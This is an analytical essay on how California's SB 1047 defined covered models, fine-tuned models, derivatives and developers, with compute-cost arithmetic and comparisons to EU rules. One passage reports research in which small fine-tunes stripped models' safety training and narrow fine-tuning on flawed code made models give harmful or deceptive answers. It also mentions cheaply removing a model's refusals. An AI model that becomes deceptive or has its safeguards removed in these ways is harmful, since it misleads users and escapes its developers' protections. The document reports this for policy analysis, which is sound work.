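Replacing "and" with "or" would have stopped the threshold from rising above 10^26 operations, but it would also have extended the bill to smaller models whenever $100 million bought fewer operations than that. At $2.74 per H100-hour, with 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of peak speed, $100 million buys about 5.2×10^25 operations. The legislature could have kept the threshold at 10^26 by leaving out the dollar test.

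Mowshowitz expected the dollar threshold to soon become the binding one. In June 2024 Mowshowitz thought 10^26 operations would likely cost less than $100 million by the end of the year, and in the later *Guide to SB 1047* (2024) was "very confident" that they would cost less than that by January 2027. Whether these predictions came true depends on the same assumptions as before. In 16-bit arithmetic on H100s, 10^26 operations cost about $133 million even on the cheapest one-year contracts in the last quarter of 2024. In 8-bit arithmetic, or on B200s in early March 2026, the cost was clearly below $100 million.

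The long-run argument does not depend on that date, because faster chips tend to make each operation cheaper over the years. But demand can push chip rental prices up for months at a time, as it did in early 2026, and the threshold would then have fallen back towards 10^26 operations. The bill's reach would have varied with the rental market, although the danger from a model of a given size does not depend on chip prices.

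The dollar test could protect startups only by exempting models that Mowshowitz wanted the bill to cover. While computing cost more than $1 per 10^18 operations, the test excluded nobody, because every model above 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million. It began to protect smaller companies only when they could train a model of that size for less. People who think safety duties should depend on what a developer can afford have reason to welcome this exemption, while those who think the duties should depend on what the model can do have reason to object. The Assembly committee accepted that the legislature might have to change the figure if models of 10^26 operations became cheaper than $100 million and proved broadly capable of critical harm.

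Mowshowitz hoped that the practical loss from the dollar test would be small. The largest models would soon use far more than $100 million of computing, so a company spending less in 2026 would be following others that had already trained larger models under the bill's rules. Under the earlier text, such a company could probably have claimed the exemption for models that were safe enough, so the dollar test would mostly have saved it paperwork.

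## Fine-tuning: when a modified model became a new covered model

Under section 22602(e)(1)(A)(ii) of SB 1047's enrolled text, fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and those operations cost more than $10 million at average cloud prices when the fine-tuning began. Whoever did the fine-tuning would have become a developer, with the same duties as a company that had trained a covered model from scratch. A smaller modification would have produced only a covered model derivative.

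Both tests applied only to the fine-tuning, so the operations used in the original training did not count towards the 3×10^25. The purpose of the fine-tuning did not matter. A company that used 3×10^25 operations to make a model more cautious would have created a new covered model, as would one that used them to teach the model virology.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than this threshold. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 1 trillion parameters would reach 3×10^25 operations after fine-tuning on 5 trillion tokens. That would take about 21 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed with 16-bit arithmetic, or 88 days on 10,000 chips. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens of medical records would take about 6×10^20 operations, or 1/50,000 of the threshold.

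The drafting was slightly careless in two places. The clause refers to fine-tuning "a covered model", but an outside company normally works on a copy, and the bill classed an unmodified copy as a derivative. Read literally, the clause might never have applied to outsiders. The legislature can hardly have meant that, because the bill's definitions of "fine-tuning" and "developer" both mention derivatives. The definitions are also inconsistent about a fine-tuning run of exactly 3×10^25 operations, though this would not have mattered in practice. Such a run was enough to create a covered model but not to make anyone its developer, because the definition of "developer" required a "greater" amount.

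### From no limit to a fixed number

Under the text introduced in February, no amount of fine-tuning made a modified model a new one. The text treated any "modified or unmodified copy" of a model as a derivative and excluded only models trained entirely independently. The duties before training applied only to covered models that were not derivatives. A company could therefore have taken a published model and trained it further with ten times the original compute without owing any of those duties.

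The original developer had to plan for what others might do with its weights. Its protocol had to give reasonable assurance either that the developer would not enable anyone to produce a derivative with hazardous capabilities, or that its safeguards would prevent critical harms. Zvi Mowshowitz considered this the biggest problem with the early bill, because a company that published its weights might be fully liable for unrelated models that others later built on them. MultiState also described derivative models as a sticking point in the negotiations.

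Under the California Legislature's amendments of 5 June, a modified model no longer counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning had used more than 25 percent of the compute that went into the original. Mowshowitz, who had suggested something very similar, called this change "The Big Fix". He argued that the original developer has done most of the work if the fine-tuning falls below 25 percent and should still bear the consequences, but that responsibility should pass to the modifier above that threshold.

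Mowshowitz strongly rejected the idea that any fine-tuning, however slight, should release the original developer from responsibility. Under such a rule, a developer could publish a model with precautions that anyone could trivially undo, and would not be responsible once somebody did. In Mowshowitz's view, that was close to having no rules for open-weight models.

The 25 percent rule still left a gap, because a heavily modified model stopped being a derivative but became a covered model only if it passed the tests for original training. Suppose a company added 3×10^25 operations to a model trained with 1.1×10^26. The result would not be a derivative, since the added operations were 27 percent of the original compute. If a court counted only the added operations, the result would not be a covered model either, and nobody would owe any duties for it.

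The amendments of 20 June closed this gap by making heavy fine-tuning a second way to create a covered model. They also replaced the percentage with a fixed figure of 3×10^25 operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had set out this wording in its analysis for the hearing two days earlier. The bill did not yet have a dollar test for fine-tuning, and the law firm Orrick's (2024) summary of 19 July does not mention one.

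Amendments in August added the $10 million test. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin described it as a "permanent" threshold to protect people who work with open-weight models. A state agency would be able to revise the number of operations, but not the $10 million. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

The same amendments made clear that a company had to reach the whole threshold through its own fine-tuning. Calvin explained that an open-weight model might have been fine-tuned by an unknown amount before its release, and that a later user could not be expected to count this. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047: What You Need to Know* (2024), a summary by an advocacy group concerned with AI risks, said that the fine-tuning test was mostly relevant to open-weight models.

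### A percentage or a fixed number

The two June rules gave similar answers for the smallest covered models and very different answers for larger ones:

| Compute used for the original model | Threshold under the 25% rule | Fixed threshold | Fixed threshold as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2.5×10^25 | 3×10^25 | 30% |
| 1.2×10^26 | 3×10^25 | 3×10^25 | 25% |
| 3×10^26 | 7.5×10^25 | 3×10^25 | 10% |
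| 10^27 | 2.5×10^26 | 3×10^25 | 3% |

The change raised the threshold slightly for models trained with fewer than 1.2×10^26 operations and lowered it for models trained with more. A company that used 5×10^25 operations to fine-tune a model trained with 10^27 would have made a derivative under the percentage rule, because it added only 5 percent. Under the fixed rule, it would have become the developer of a new covered model.

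A percentage rule fits well with the idea that responsibility should follow the share of the work. For a dense model, it also translates easily into data. The number of parameters is the same in the original training and the fine-tuning, so 25 percent of the compute means 25 percent as many tokens.

Oddly, a fixed threshold makes it easier to create a new covered model by fine-tuning a larger model, even when the data is the same. Fine-tuning a model of 1 trillion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2×10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. Fine-tuning a model of 4 trillion parameters on the same data takes 4.8×10^25 operations and creates a new covered model.

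On the other hand, a percentage rule can exempt very large projects. Under the June rule, a company could have added 2×10^26 operations to a model trained with 10^27 and still had only a derivative. That is twice the compute threshold for a model trained from scratch, and at $1 per 10^18 operations it would have cost $200 million. A company spending that much could surely afford to write a safety protocol. It would also know far more than the original developer about how its new data had changed the model. For a bill aimed at well-resourced companies, the fixed rule seems the better choice, even though it would sometimes have imposed full duties on a company that did a small share of the training.

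The fixed rule was also easier to apply, because a modifier can calculate 25 percent of the original compute only if it knows the original compute, which developers often keep secret. Under the 5 June text, a developer that gave others access in a form that allowed fine-tuning therefore had to tell them enough to work out whether they had reached the threshold. Mowshowitz took this to mean disclosing how many FLOPs the original model was trained on.

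With a fixed threshold, a modifier needed to know only how many operations it had used and whether the original model was covered. It could usually have learned whether the original was covered from public documents, because the enrolled bill required developers of covered models to publish a redacted copy of their safety protocols.

### The European one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the "provider" of the result, a role similar to SB 1047's developer. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 say that this should happen only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the guidelines, using more than a third of the original training compute for the modification is an indication of such a change.

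For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the European threshold is about 3.3×10^25, close to SB 1047's figure. For a model trained with 10^27, it is 3.3×10^26, eleven times SB 1047's. The Commission defends the percentage by arguing that the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, so a relative threshold is the way to treat models of different sizes equally.

The Commission's rule for cases where the original developer keeps its training compute secret also puts the burden on the modifier. If the modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 operations. A company that fine-tunes a model trained with 10^26 operations would thus face a threshold a tenth as high as if it had known that figure or been able to estimate it. California's short-lived duty to share information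 would have avoided this.

In Europe, the obligations of a new provider whose modification crosses the threshold depend on the original model. If the original was an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original had systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the new provider must meet all the safety obligations. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

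The non-binding guidelines are less rigid than SB 1047 would have been. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says that each case needs its own assessment and that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. In the guidelines, it acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the one-third criterion and describes the criterion as primarily forward-looking.

### What $10 million would have bought

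The fine-tuning thresholds coincide at a much lower price than the thresholds for original training:

$10 million / (3×10^25 operations) ≈ $0.33 per 10^18 operations

When compute cost more than $0.33 per 10^18 operations, every fine-tuning run that passed the compute test also cost more than $10 million, so the dollar test excluded none of them. The corresponding figure for original training was $1.

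Prices in 2024 were well above that level. Jack Clark's estimates of $70 million to $110 million for 10^26 operations work out at $0.70 to $1.10 per 10^18:

| Price per 10^18 operations | Cost of 3×10^25 operations | Operations that $10 million buys | Operations needed to pass both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.10 | $33 million | 0.9×10^25 | 3×10^25 |
| $0.70 | $21 million | 1.4×10^25 | 3×10^25 |
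| $0.33 | $10 million | 3×10^25 | 3×10^25 |
| $0.10 | $3 million | 10^26 | 10^26 |

At Clark's prices, a startup would have had to spend at least $21 million on fine-tuning to reach the required 3×10^25 operations. One that spent $12 million might have wrongly assumed that it was covered, because supporters presented $10 million as the dividing line. Even at the lowest price in the previous section, for B200 chips in early March 2026 with 8-bit arithmetic, those operations would cost about $10.7 million.

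The $10 million test would have mattered mainly in the future. If computing became much cheaper, the test would have kept the rule from applying to companies with modest budgets. It also would have limited the effect of the state agency's power to revise the compute threshold. If the agency had lowered the threshold to 10^24 operations when computing cost $1 per 10^18 operations, a company would still have needed to use more than 10^25 operations to exceed $10 million.

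### The committee's doubt

The Assembly privacy committee proposed the fixed threshold but doubted whether it made sense. In its analysis, the committee called the fine-tuning threshold a "more serious issue" than the possibility that 10^26 operations might be the wrong number for original training. The original developer would be responsible for the model's safety until somebody had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the original compute, and the committee wrote that "It is not clear that this is possible."

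The committee supported its doubt by comparing the amount of data used to train GPT-4 with the amount needed to change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning. According to leaked specifications, which the committee thought were probably roughly right but might not be entirely reliable, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI said that its models' behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. At about 2,048 tokens per example, 100 examples come to roughly 200,000 tokens.

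GPT-4's original training data was about 65 million times larger than the amount of fine-tuning that could start to change the model's behaviour. GPT-4 was too small to be a covered model, but if the same 30 percent threshold had applied to its 13 trillion training tokens, responsibility would have passed to the modifier only after 3.9 trillion tokens of fine-tuning. That is about 20 million times the amount that could start to change the model's behaviour.

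A model can learn to write in a different tone without becoming better at designing weapons, so the comparison does not show that 200,000 tokens can make a safe model dangerous. But if a model already has dangerous knowledge and its developer has only trained it to refuse certain requests, a small amount of fine-tuning may be enough to remove the refusals. Adding knowledge that the model lacks generally takes more data.

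Research in 2025 and 2026 strengthened the committee's concern. Researchers repeatedly undid the safety training of large models by fine-tuning them on small sets of examples. They also found that fine-tuning a model on a few thousand examples of one narrow kind, such as code with hidden security flaws, could make it give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. These experiments used a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original models.

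The committee hoped that better evidence would eventually show how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe, and that the state could then adjust the threshold. Adjusting it would not have worked for small modifications. Fine-tuning a model of 1 trillion parameters on 200,000 tokens takes 1.2×10^18 operations, which cost about a dollar at Clark's prices. A threshold anywhere near that level would have classified almost every hobbyist who fine-tuned a covered model as a developer, and the $10 million test later ruled out a threshold that low.

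The threshold is easier to defend as a way of dividing responsibility. Someone who spends a few hundred dollars removing a model's refusals is unlikely to write a safety protocol or hire an auditor, whatever the law requires, but the original developer can test the same modification before release. The enrolled bill required the developer's protocol to describe in detail how its tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications.

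Such testing is cheap for small modifications but expensive for those just below the threshold. At Clark's prices, a developer would have had to spend $20 million to $32 million to find out what 2.9×10^25 operations of fine-tuning could do to its model, and would still have had to guess which data a future modifier might use. A modifier could have trained the model on a huge collection of biological data that the original developer did not have. The committee's doubt is most convincing in these cases, because the original developer knows least about the modification and the modifier can afford to do its own testing.

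The final bill eased the problem somewhat by requiring less of the original developer. The version the committee analyzed would have made the developer provide "reasonable assurance" that its models and their derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk. The August amendments changed this to "reasonable care", which Calvin described as the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. A developer that had tested sensibly would not necessarily have broken the law if someone later found a modification it had missed.

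### Reinforcement learning and the threshold

In 2024, a fine-tuning run of 3×10^25 operations was hard to imagine because it was larger than the whole training of most leading models. Such runs became easier to imagine as reinforcement learning grew from a short finishing step into a stage for which, by 2025, some developers were using compute comparable to pre-training. If a company applied reinforcement learning on that scale to an open-weight model trained with 10^26 operations, it would use about three times the fine-tuning threshold.

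Reinforcement learning probably counted as fine-tuning, which the bill defined as adjusting a trained model's weights "by exposing it to additional data". The model generates much of this data by attempting tasks, but the tasks, attempts and scores are all new to it.

The harder problem is again which operations to count. Suppose a company uses 4×10^25 operations for reinforcement learning on a covered model, of which 2.5×10^25 produce the attempts and 1.5×10^25 adjust the weights. The company has a new covered model if all of these operations count, but a derivative if only the adjustments do.

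The original developer could also have crossed the fine-tuning threshold with its own model. If it had added 4×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning before release, most people would have considered that part of the original training. If it had done so a year after release, the bill's text suggests that it would have created a second covered model, which would have needed a protocol before the new training began. This question doesn't arise in Europe, because under the Commission's rule a provider's later work belongs to the same model.

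### Fine-tuning a model that was not covered

The definition is hardest to apply when two companies train the same model and neither does enough training on its own to make it a covered model. Company A trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and publishes the weights. Company B then trains it with another 3×10^25. The finished model has received 1.2×10^26 operations, which would cost $120 million at $1 per 10^18 operations.

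Company B's work would not have counted as fine-tuning under the enrolled bill, because A's model was neither a covered model nor derived from one. The 5 June text had defined fine-tuning more broadly, as further training of any AI model that had finished its initial training.

Read literally, the test for original training did cover the finished model. It required that a model be "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, but not that one company perform them all. However, the bill defined a developer as a person who trained a model "using a sufficient quantity of computing power and cost", and neither A nor B had done so. The finished model could therefore have been a covered model with no developer to owe the safety duties.

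A court could have avoided this by treating B as the developer, because B's training took the total past the threshold. But B would then have owed the full duties after spending $30 million, although a model that did not start from a covered one normally had to cost more than $100 million to be covered. That reading would also be hard to reconcile with Calvin's explanation that a company had to reach the fine-tuning threshold by itself. More likely, neither company would have owed any duties.

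The result would have been reversed if A had used 12 percent more operations, or 1.01×10^26, at the same price. A's model would then have been covered, and B's training would have counted as fine-tuning. At exactly 3×10^25 operations, that fine-tuning would have created a new covered model. B would have needed a few more operations to be its developer, because the definition of developer required a number "greater" than 3×10^25.

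The percentage rules lead to different results. Company B used exactly a third of A's compute (3×10^25 against 9×10^25), so under California's 5 June text its model would not have been a derivative. In Europe, B would have just missed the Commission's criterion of "greater than a third". Any larger run would have met it.

Two companies could not have exploited the gap by agreeing to share the work. The bill's definition of a "person" included a "group of persons acting in concert", so a court could have treated A and B as a single developer that had performed all 1.2×10^26 operations. The gap applied to companies that acted independently, as people normally do when they use open-weight models.

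Cheaper computing would have widened the gap, because a model was also not covered if it cost too little to train. At $0.50 per 10^18 operations, a model trained with 1.8×10^26 operations would have cost $90 million, below the $100 million threshold. Another company could then have trained it with a further 10^26 operations for $50 million. This further training would have been more than three times the compute threshold for fine-tuning and five times the dollar threshold, but neither threshold would have applied, because the original model was not covered.

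## Covered model derivative: copies and lesser modifications

A covered model derivative was a copy of a covered model, modified or unmodified, that did not count as a new covered model. The term mattered mainly to the original developer, which had some duties for copies of its model even after others had modified them.

### The four kinds of derivative

Section 22602(f) of the California Legislature's enrolled text listed four kinds:

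| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| An unmodified copy | A university downloads the published weights of a covered model and runs them on its own computers |
| A copy with post-training modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning" | A company gives its copy access to a web browser, or removes a filter that blocks dangerous requests |
| A copy with a limited amount of fine-tuning | A company spends $24 million fine-tuning its copy with 2.4×10^25 operations |
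| A copy combined with other software | A software company builds its copy into a program that helps engineers write code |

The bill defined a post-training modification as any change to a model's capabilities, and its examples included combining the model with other software. The second and fourth kinds of derivative therefore overlapped, but this had no practical effect because the same duties applied to all four kinds.

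Whether a modified copy was of the second or third kind depended on how it was modified. Training a copy on a few hundred examples to stop it from refusing requests was fine-tuning, but getting the same result by editing the weights directly, without additional data, was arguably a modification unrelated to fine-tuning. A flaw in the wording of the third kind gave this distinction some importance that it should not have had.

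### What the original developer owed for derivatives

If a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can remove its safeguards. The bill therefore required the original developer to consider derivatives before training the model and again before releasing it. Some duties extended to derivatives in anyone's hands, while others applied only to those "controlled by the developer":

| Duty of the original developer | Which derivatives |
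|---|---|
| Plan and test for unreasonable risks in the safety protocol | All |
| Take reasonable care to add safeguards before use or release | All |
| Take reasonable care to make harmful actions traceable to the model | All |
| Protect against theft and unsafe modification | Those it controlled |
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | Those it controlled |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Those it controlled |

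This division matches what a developer can do. Before release, a developer can test how easily someone could turn its model to harmful uses, but it cannot shut down a copy on someone else's computer. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the sponsors' guide to the bill, explained that once a developer had released a model's weights, copies that other people used were outside its control and outside the shutdown duty.

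The bill did not define control. If a customer fine-tuned a model through the developer's website, the modified copy would stay on the developer's machines, and the developer would presumably control it. It is less clear whether the developer would control a copy if it licensed the weights to a cloud company but could demand their deletion under the contract.

The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that an earlier version might make developers liable for uses they could not control. The Chamber argued, in a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted, that liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm. Mowshowitz had the opposite concern about the shutdown duty, which applied only to copies the developer controlled. He regarded this limit as a special exemption for open-weight models and warned that nobody could recall a dangerous one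 after its release.

The August amendments also limited the original developer's exposure by counting a harm only if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled it. In Calvin's example, a criminal modifies a safe model to make it highly dangerous. If the criminal could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch just as easily, the original developer would not be responsible.

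### The copying loophole

Until June 2024, the bill exempted derivatives from most of its requirements, so that people who built on someone else's model would not have to repeat the original developer's safety work. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, a guide to the earlier text, said that anyone whose model was a derivative did not need to do anything, because all the requirements fell on the original developer.

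The Assembly committee noticed that the definition did not require a derivative to belong to someone other than the original model's developer. A developer could train a model, copy it unaltered to different hardware and claim that the copy was an exempt derivative. Companies could have made this claim without changing their usual practice, because they routinely copy a finished model from the machines that trained it to the machines that serve users, so almost every model in commercial use is a copy.

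The loophole was probably narrower than the committee suggested. A developer could not have used copying to avoid the duties that applied before training, because there was not yet a model to copy. The definition of a full shutdown expressly included copies on the developer's own machines. The duties before commercial use fell on the developer of the "nonderivative version", and a company that copied its own model would still have been that developer. A court might well have rejected the argument that copying removed a developer's duties, but the committee had good reason not to rely on that.

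Amendments to SB 1047 rewrote its duties to apply to "covered models and covered model derivatives" and made developers responsible for both, so a developer could not avoid those duties by calling its model a copy.

### The cheap fine-tunes that the definition left out

The committee's June wording for the third kind of derivative covered any copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations, whatever the cost. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described the 3 July version in much the same way.

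In August the legislature added the $10 million test for fine-tuning and introduced an error into the definition of a derivative. In the enrolled text, the third kind is a copy fine-tuned with computing power "not exceeding" 3×10^25 operations, the cost of which "exceeds" $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out every copy that cost $10 million or less to fine-tune, which is nearly all of them. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows the same wording in the text of 22 August, six days before the Assembly passed the bill.

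The cost phrase also appears in the definition of a new covered model, and the drafters probably copied it from there. It makes sense in that definition because a fine-tuned model had to pass both the compute test and the dollar test to count as new. To describe the models that failed, the drafters reversed only the compute test. They also needed to reverse the dollar test and join the two with "or", so that the definition covered models fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations or at a cost of no more than $10 million.

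The table compares the literal result with the one that the legislature apparently intended:

| Fine-tuning of a covered model | Cost above $10 million | Cost of $10 million or less |
|---|---|---|
| **More than 3×10^25 operations** | As written: new covered model. As intended: new covered model. | As written: neither. As intended: derivative. |
| **Fewer than 3×10^25 operations** | As written: derivative. As intended: derivative. | As written: neither. As intended: derivative. |

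A fine-tuning run of exactly 3×10^25 operations that costs more than $10 million produces a model that is both a new covered model and a derivative, because one definition includes runs "equal to or greater than" that number and the other includes runs "not exceeding" it. This overlap would have disappeared once the state agency set its own threshold, because the definitions for that later period use "exceeds" and "not exceeding". But those definitions repeat the mistake about cost.

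Read literally, the category of fine-tuned derivatives is narrow. At $1 per 10^18 operations, $10 million buys 10^25 operations, so only fine-tuning runs of more than 10^25 and up to 3×10^25 operations would produce a derivative. A model with 1 trillion parameters would have to be fine-tuned on roughly 1.7 to 5 trillion tokens to fall in that range. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens of medical records would cost about $600 and produce neither a derivative nor a new covered model. If the price fell below about $0.33 per 10^18 operations, the category would be empty, because no run of 3×10^25 operations or fewer could cost more than $10 million.

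The literal reading would also have reopened the copying loophole in a slightly different form. A developer could have fine-tuned its own model for $600, withdrawn the original and offered only the new version. It could then have argued that it had no duty to maintain a way to shut down the new version, to report incidents involving it or to file annual statements about it.

Some duties would still have worked. The protocol had to describe how the developer tested for the risks of post-training modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning of any size. If someone cheaply removed a published model's refusals and used it to help build a weapon, a court could also have found that the original covered model had "materially enabled" the harm. The gap was most serious for duties that applied to a particular copy, such as shutdown and incident reporting.

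### How commentators read the definition

No commentator seems to have pointed out the mistake, so the criticism rests on a reading of the text. Summaries from the time described the third kind of derivative in incompatible ways:

- The sponsors' *Section-By-Section Summary* defined a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model, with no limits on operations or cost.
- The law firm Pillsbury also left out the limits and simply included a covered model "that has been fine-tuned".
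- Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) repeated the literal wording, including the cost condition, without comment. It listed only three kinds of derivative and omitted copies combined with other software.
- Covington's *California Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2024) reversed the compute condition. It wrote that fine-tuned derivatives had to use "at least" 3×10^25 operations worth more than $10 million, which is really the test for a new covered model.

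Covington's mistake is easy to understand. A minimum cost makes sense beside a minimum number of operations, and very little sense beside a maximum.

The sponsors' version is simplified, since it would also include heavily fine-tuned models, but it is the best guide to how they meant the bill to treat cheap fine-tunes. Mowshowitz, who went through the August text clause by clause, also concluded that the original developer was still responsible for a model that someone else fine-tuned for less than $10 million or with fewer operations than the threshold.

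### How a court might have repaired it

The simplest fix would have been to read the third kind of derivative as including every fine-tuned copy that was not a new covered model. Section 7 of the bill would have supported this reading by requiring courts to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes". The bill's history also supports it. The June text had no cost condition. In explaining the August amendment, Calvin described the $10 million test as protection for people who fine-tune models, and did not suggest that the original developer should stop being responsible for small modifications.

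A developer facing a lawsuit would have replied that the word "exceeds" is clear and that courts should not add duties that the law's text does not contain. It might have added that the August amendments were meant to help open-weight models, so the legislature could have wanted to free their developers from responsibility for small changes made by other people.

Under that last argument, the original developer would be responsible for a stranger's $20 million fine-tuning run, which is expensive to test for and hard to foresee, but not for a $600 one, which it could easily have tried itself before release. It is hard to see why a legislature would choose this on purpose, so a court would probably have accepted the repair, although a developer could not have been certain of that in advance.

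The fourth kind of derivative is "a copy of a covered model that has been combined with other software". Weights need software to run, so almost any fine-tuned copy in use also fits this definition. The clause has no limit on operations or cost, so a court could have applied it to the $600 medical model as soon as someone built it into a program for doctors.

This solution needs no change to the wording, but it makes the definition too broad. A model that someone had fine-tuned for $50 million also needs software to run. It would therefore be a derivative of the original as well as a new covered model, and the original developer would remain responsible for it, even though the fine-tuning thresholds were supposed to transfer responsibility to the modifier. The clause on limited fine-tuning would also have had almost no purpose. And fine-tuned weights published without any software might still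 fall outside the definition.

The Government Operations Agency could revise only the operation counts, so the legislature would have had to pass a short amendment in a later session to correct the mistake.

### Whether a fine-tuned copy was "trained using" 10^26 operations

A third possible fix starts from the definition of a covered model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.1×10^26 operations and someone fine-tunes a copy with another 6×10^20. All those operations produced the copy's weights, so the copy seems to be a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations. If the original also passed the dollar test, the copy would be a covered model in its own right, however little the fine-tuning cost.

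Fine-tuning the model with 6×10^20 operations would not have made someone a developer, because that amount is far below the fine-tuning threshold. The original developer would have stayed responsible, which the legislature apparently wanted.

Applied generally, however, this reading makes the definition of a derivative pointless. An unmodified copy is also the product of more than 10^26 operations, so every copy would be a covered model and the second category would be unnecessary. The better view is that the training test applies to the original model and the derivative clause applies to its copies. A court might still have used the broader reading as a fallback for cheap fine-tunes, on the grounds that a copy that fits no other category remains a covered model.

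Repeated fine-tuning creates a further difficulty. If five unconnected companies fine-tune that model in turn, each starting from the previous company's version and using 2.5×10^25 operations, together they add 1.25×10^26 operations, more than the original training used. None of them is a developer, because each stayed below the threshold.

The status of the final model depends on whether the operations from all five rounds of fine-tuning are added together. The derivative clause did not say that one person had to do all the fine-tuning, so the rounds could be counted together. In that case, the model has passed the limit and is a new covered model without a developer. If each round counts separately, the model is still a derivative, and the original developer has to take reasonable care over a model that received most of its training from others. The second reading fits better with Calvin's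 explanation that nobody should have to count other people's earlier fine-tuning. It also leaves somebody responsible, although the original developer could hardly have foreseen all five rounds.

### Models trained on a covered model's outputs

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. It can acquire many of the teacher's abilities, but it has its own weights, and its developer may never have had access to the teacher's weights.

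A distilled model was not a covered model derivative under the enrolled bill. All four kinds of derivative began with a copy of a covered model, and distillation copies a model's behaviour without copying the model itself. The text before 20 June was less clear. It defined a derivative as a model that was "a derivative of another artificial intelligence model" and listed copies and combinations with software as examples. It also excluded any "entirely independently trained" model, which does not obviously describe a model trained on another model's answers. The June amendments replaced this open definition with a closed list and removed the exclusion.

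The student could still be a covered model if its own training passed both tests, but distillation makes that less likely. Suppose a company trains a student with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens written by a teacher with 1 trillion parameters:

| Part of the work | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 6×10^24 |
| Generating the teacher's outputs | 2×10^25 |
| Total | 2.6×10^25 |

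Even if a court counted the operations that produced the training data, the student model would reach only 26 percent of the compute threshold. It would meet the threshold only if the court also counted the teacher model's original training, which the European Commission's guidelines expressly exclude. SB 1047 had no provision on distillation, though New York's legislature later included one in its own frontier model bill.

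The teacher's developer would still have had its duties if it sold only the student. It would have needed a safety protocol before training the teacher. It would also have had to assess the teacher and add safeguards before starting the distillation, because producing data for a different model goes beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

An outside company that collected the teacher's answers through a public website would have had no duties under the bill for a student of this size. The teacher's developer would have had to consider whether its model could help someone create "another covered model" in a dangerous way, but this student would not have been a covered model. The bill would not have required anyone to test the student before its release. If the student then helped to cause mass casualties, the state could have argued that the teacher had materially enabled the harm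 and that its developer should have taken reasonable care to prevent it.

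## Developer: who owed the duties

SB 1047's enrolled text defined a developer as "a person that performs the initial training of a covered model", either from scratch or by fine-tuning above the thresholds. Someone who only owned, hosted, sold or lightly modified a covered model was not a developer.

### From owning a model to training it

The bill as introduced in February 2024 defined a developer much more broadly, as anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" an AI model. It excluded machine-learning operations platforms (services that help other companies train and run models), AI infrastructure platforms, computing clusters, application developers using "sourced models", and end-users. Of these five categories, it defined only operations platforms and computing clusters.

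The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought that these exclusions created loopholes. It asked whether OpenAI would stop being a developer if it bought a computing cluster and used it only to train its next model. A court would probably have held that OpenAI was still a developer, because it is a company and not a computing cluster. Other exclusions were harder to apply. For example, a company that heavily retrained an open-weight model and built a product on it would have been both the creator of a model and an application developer using a sourced one.

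In June the committee replaced the definition of "developer" with one that focused on "persons who are in the position to comply with the bill's requirements". Only the company that trains a model can write a safety protocol before training starts, so the new definition suited the duties.

The enrolled text also dropped owners from the definition of developer. Suppose a company trained a covered model and then sold the weights, with all rights, to another company. The buyer would have been a developer under the February text because it owned the model, but not under the enrolled text, because it had not trained it. The seller would still have been the developer but would no longer have controlled the model, so nobody would have been required to report incidents involving the model or to be able to shut it down. A buyer that merged with the seller would normally have taken over its legal obligations,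 so the gap mainly concerned sales of a model on its own.

The enrolled text would have voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability to someone in exchange for access to the developer's products. So a company could not have published its weights under a licence that made downloaders pay for the company's own violations.

The bill did not specify who "performs" training on rented machines. The cloud company runs the hardware, but the customer chooses the data and the model's design. Since the bill gave operators of computing clusters separate, lighter duties, the customer was almost certainly the developer.

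### Who counted as a person

The bill defined "person" to include individuals, companies, partnerships, associations and "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert".

The word "nongovernmental" seems to exclude public bodies. A federal agency that trained a covered model would have owed no duties. The University of California, a public institution, would probably have been outside the definition too, while Stanford, which is private, would have been inside it. The University of California's status is arguable because it is legally a public corporation and the list includes corporations, but the words "any other nongovernmental organization" suggest that everything on the list is nongovernmental.

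This weakens one of the objections the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li raised against the bill in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...* (2024). Li accepted that academic models were below the threshold, but warned that the bill would cover universities if public investment in their computing grew. That could have happened to private universities, but probably not to public ones.

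A private company working for the federal government still counted as a person under the bill. The safety duties did not apply to its products to the extent that those duties would "strictly conflict" with its federal contract. If the company also sold the model to ordinary customers, it owed the full duties for that use.

### Companies outside California

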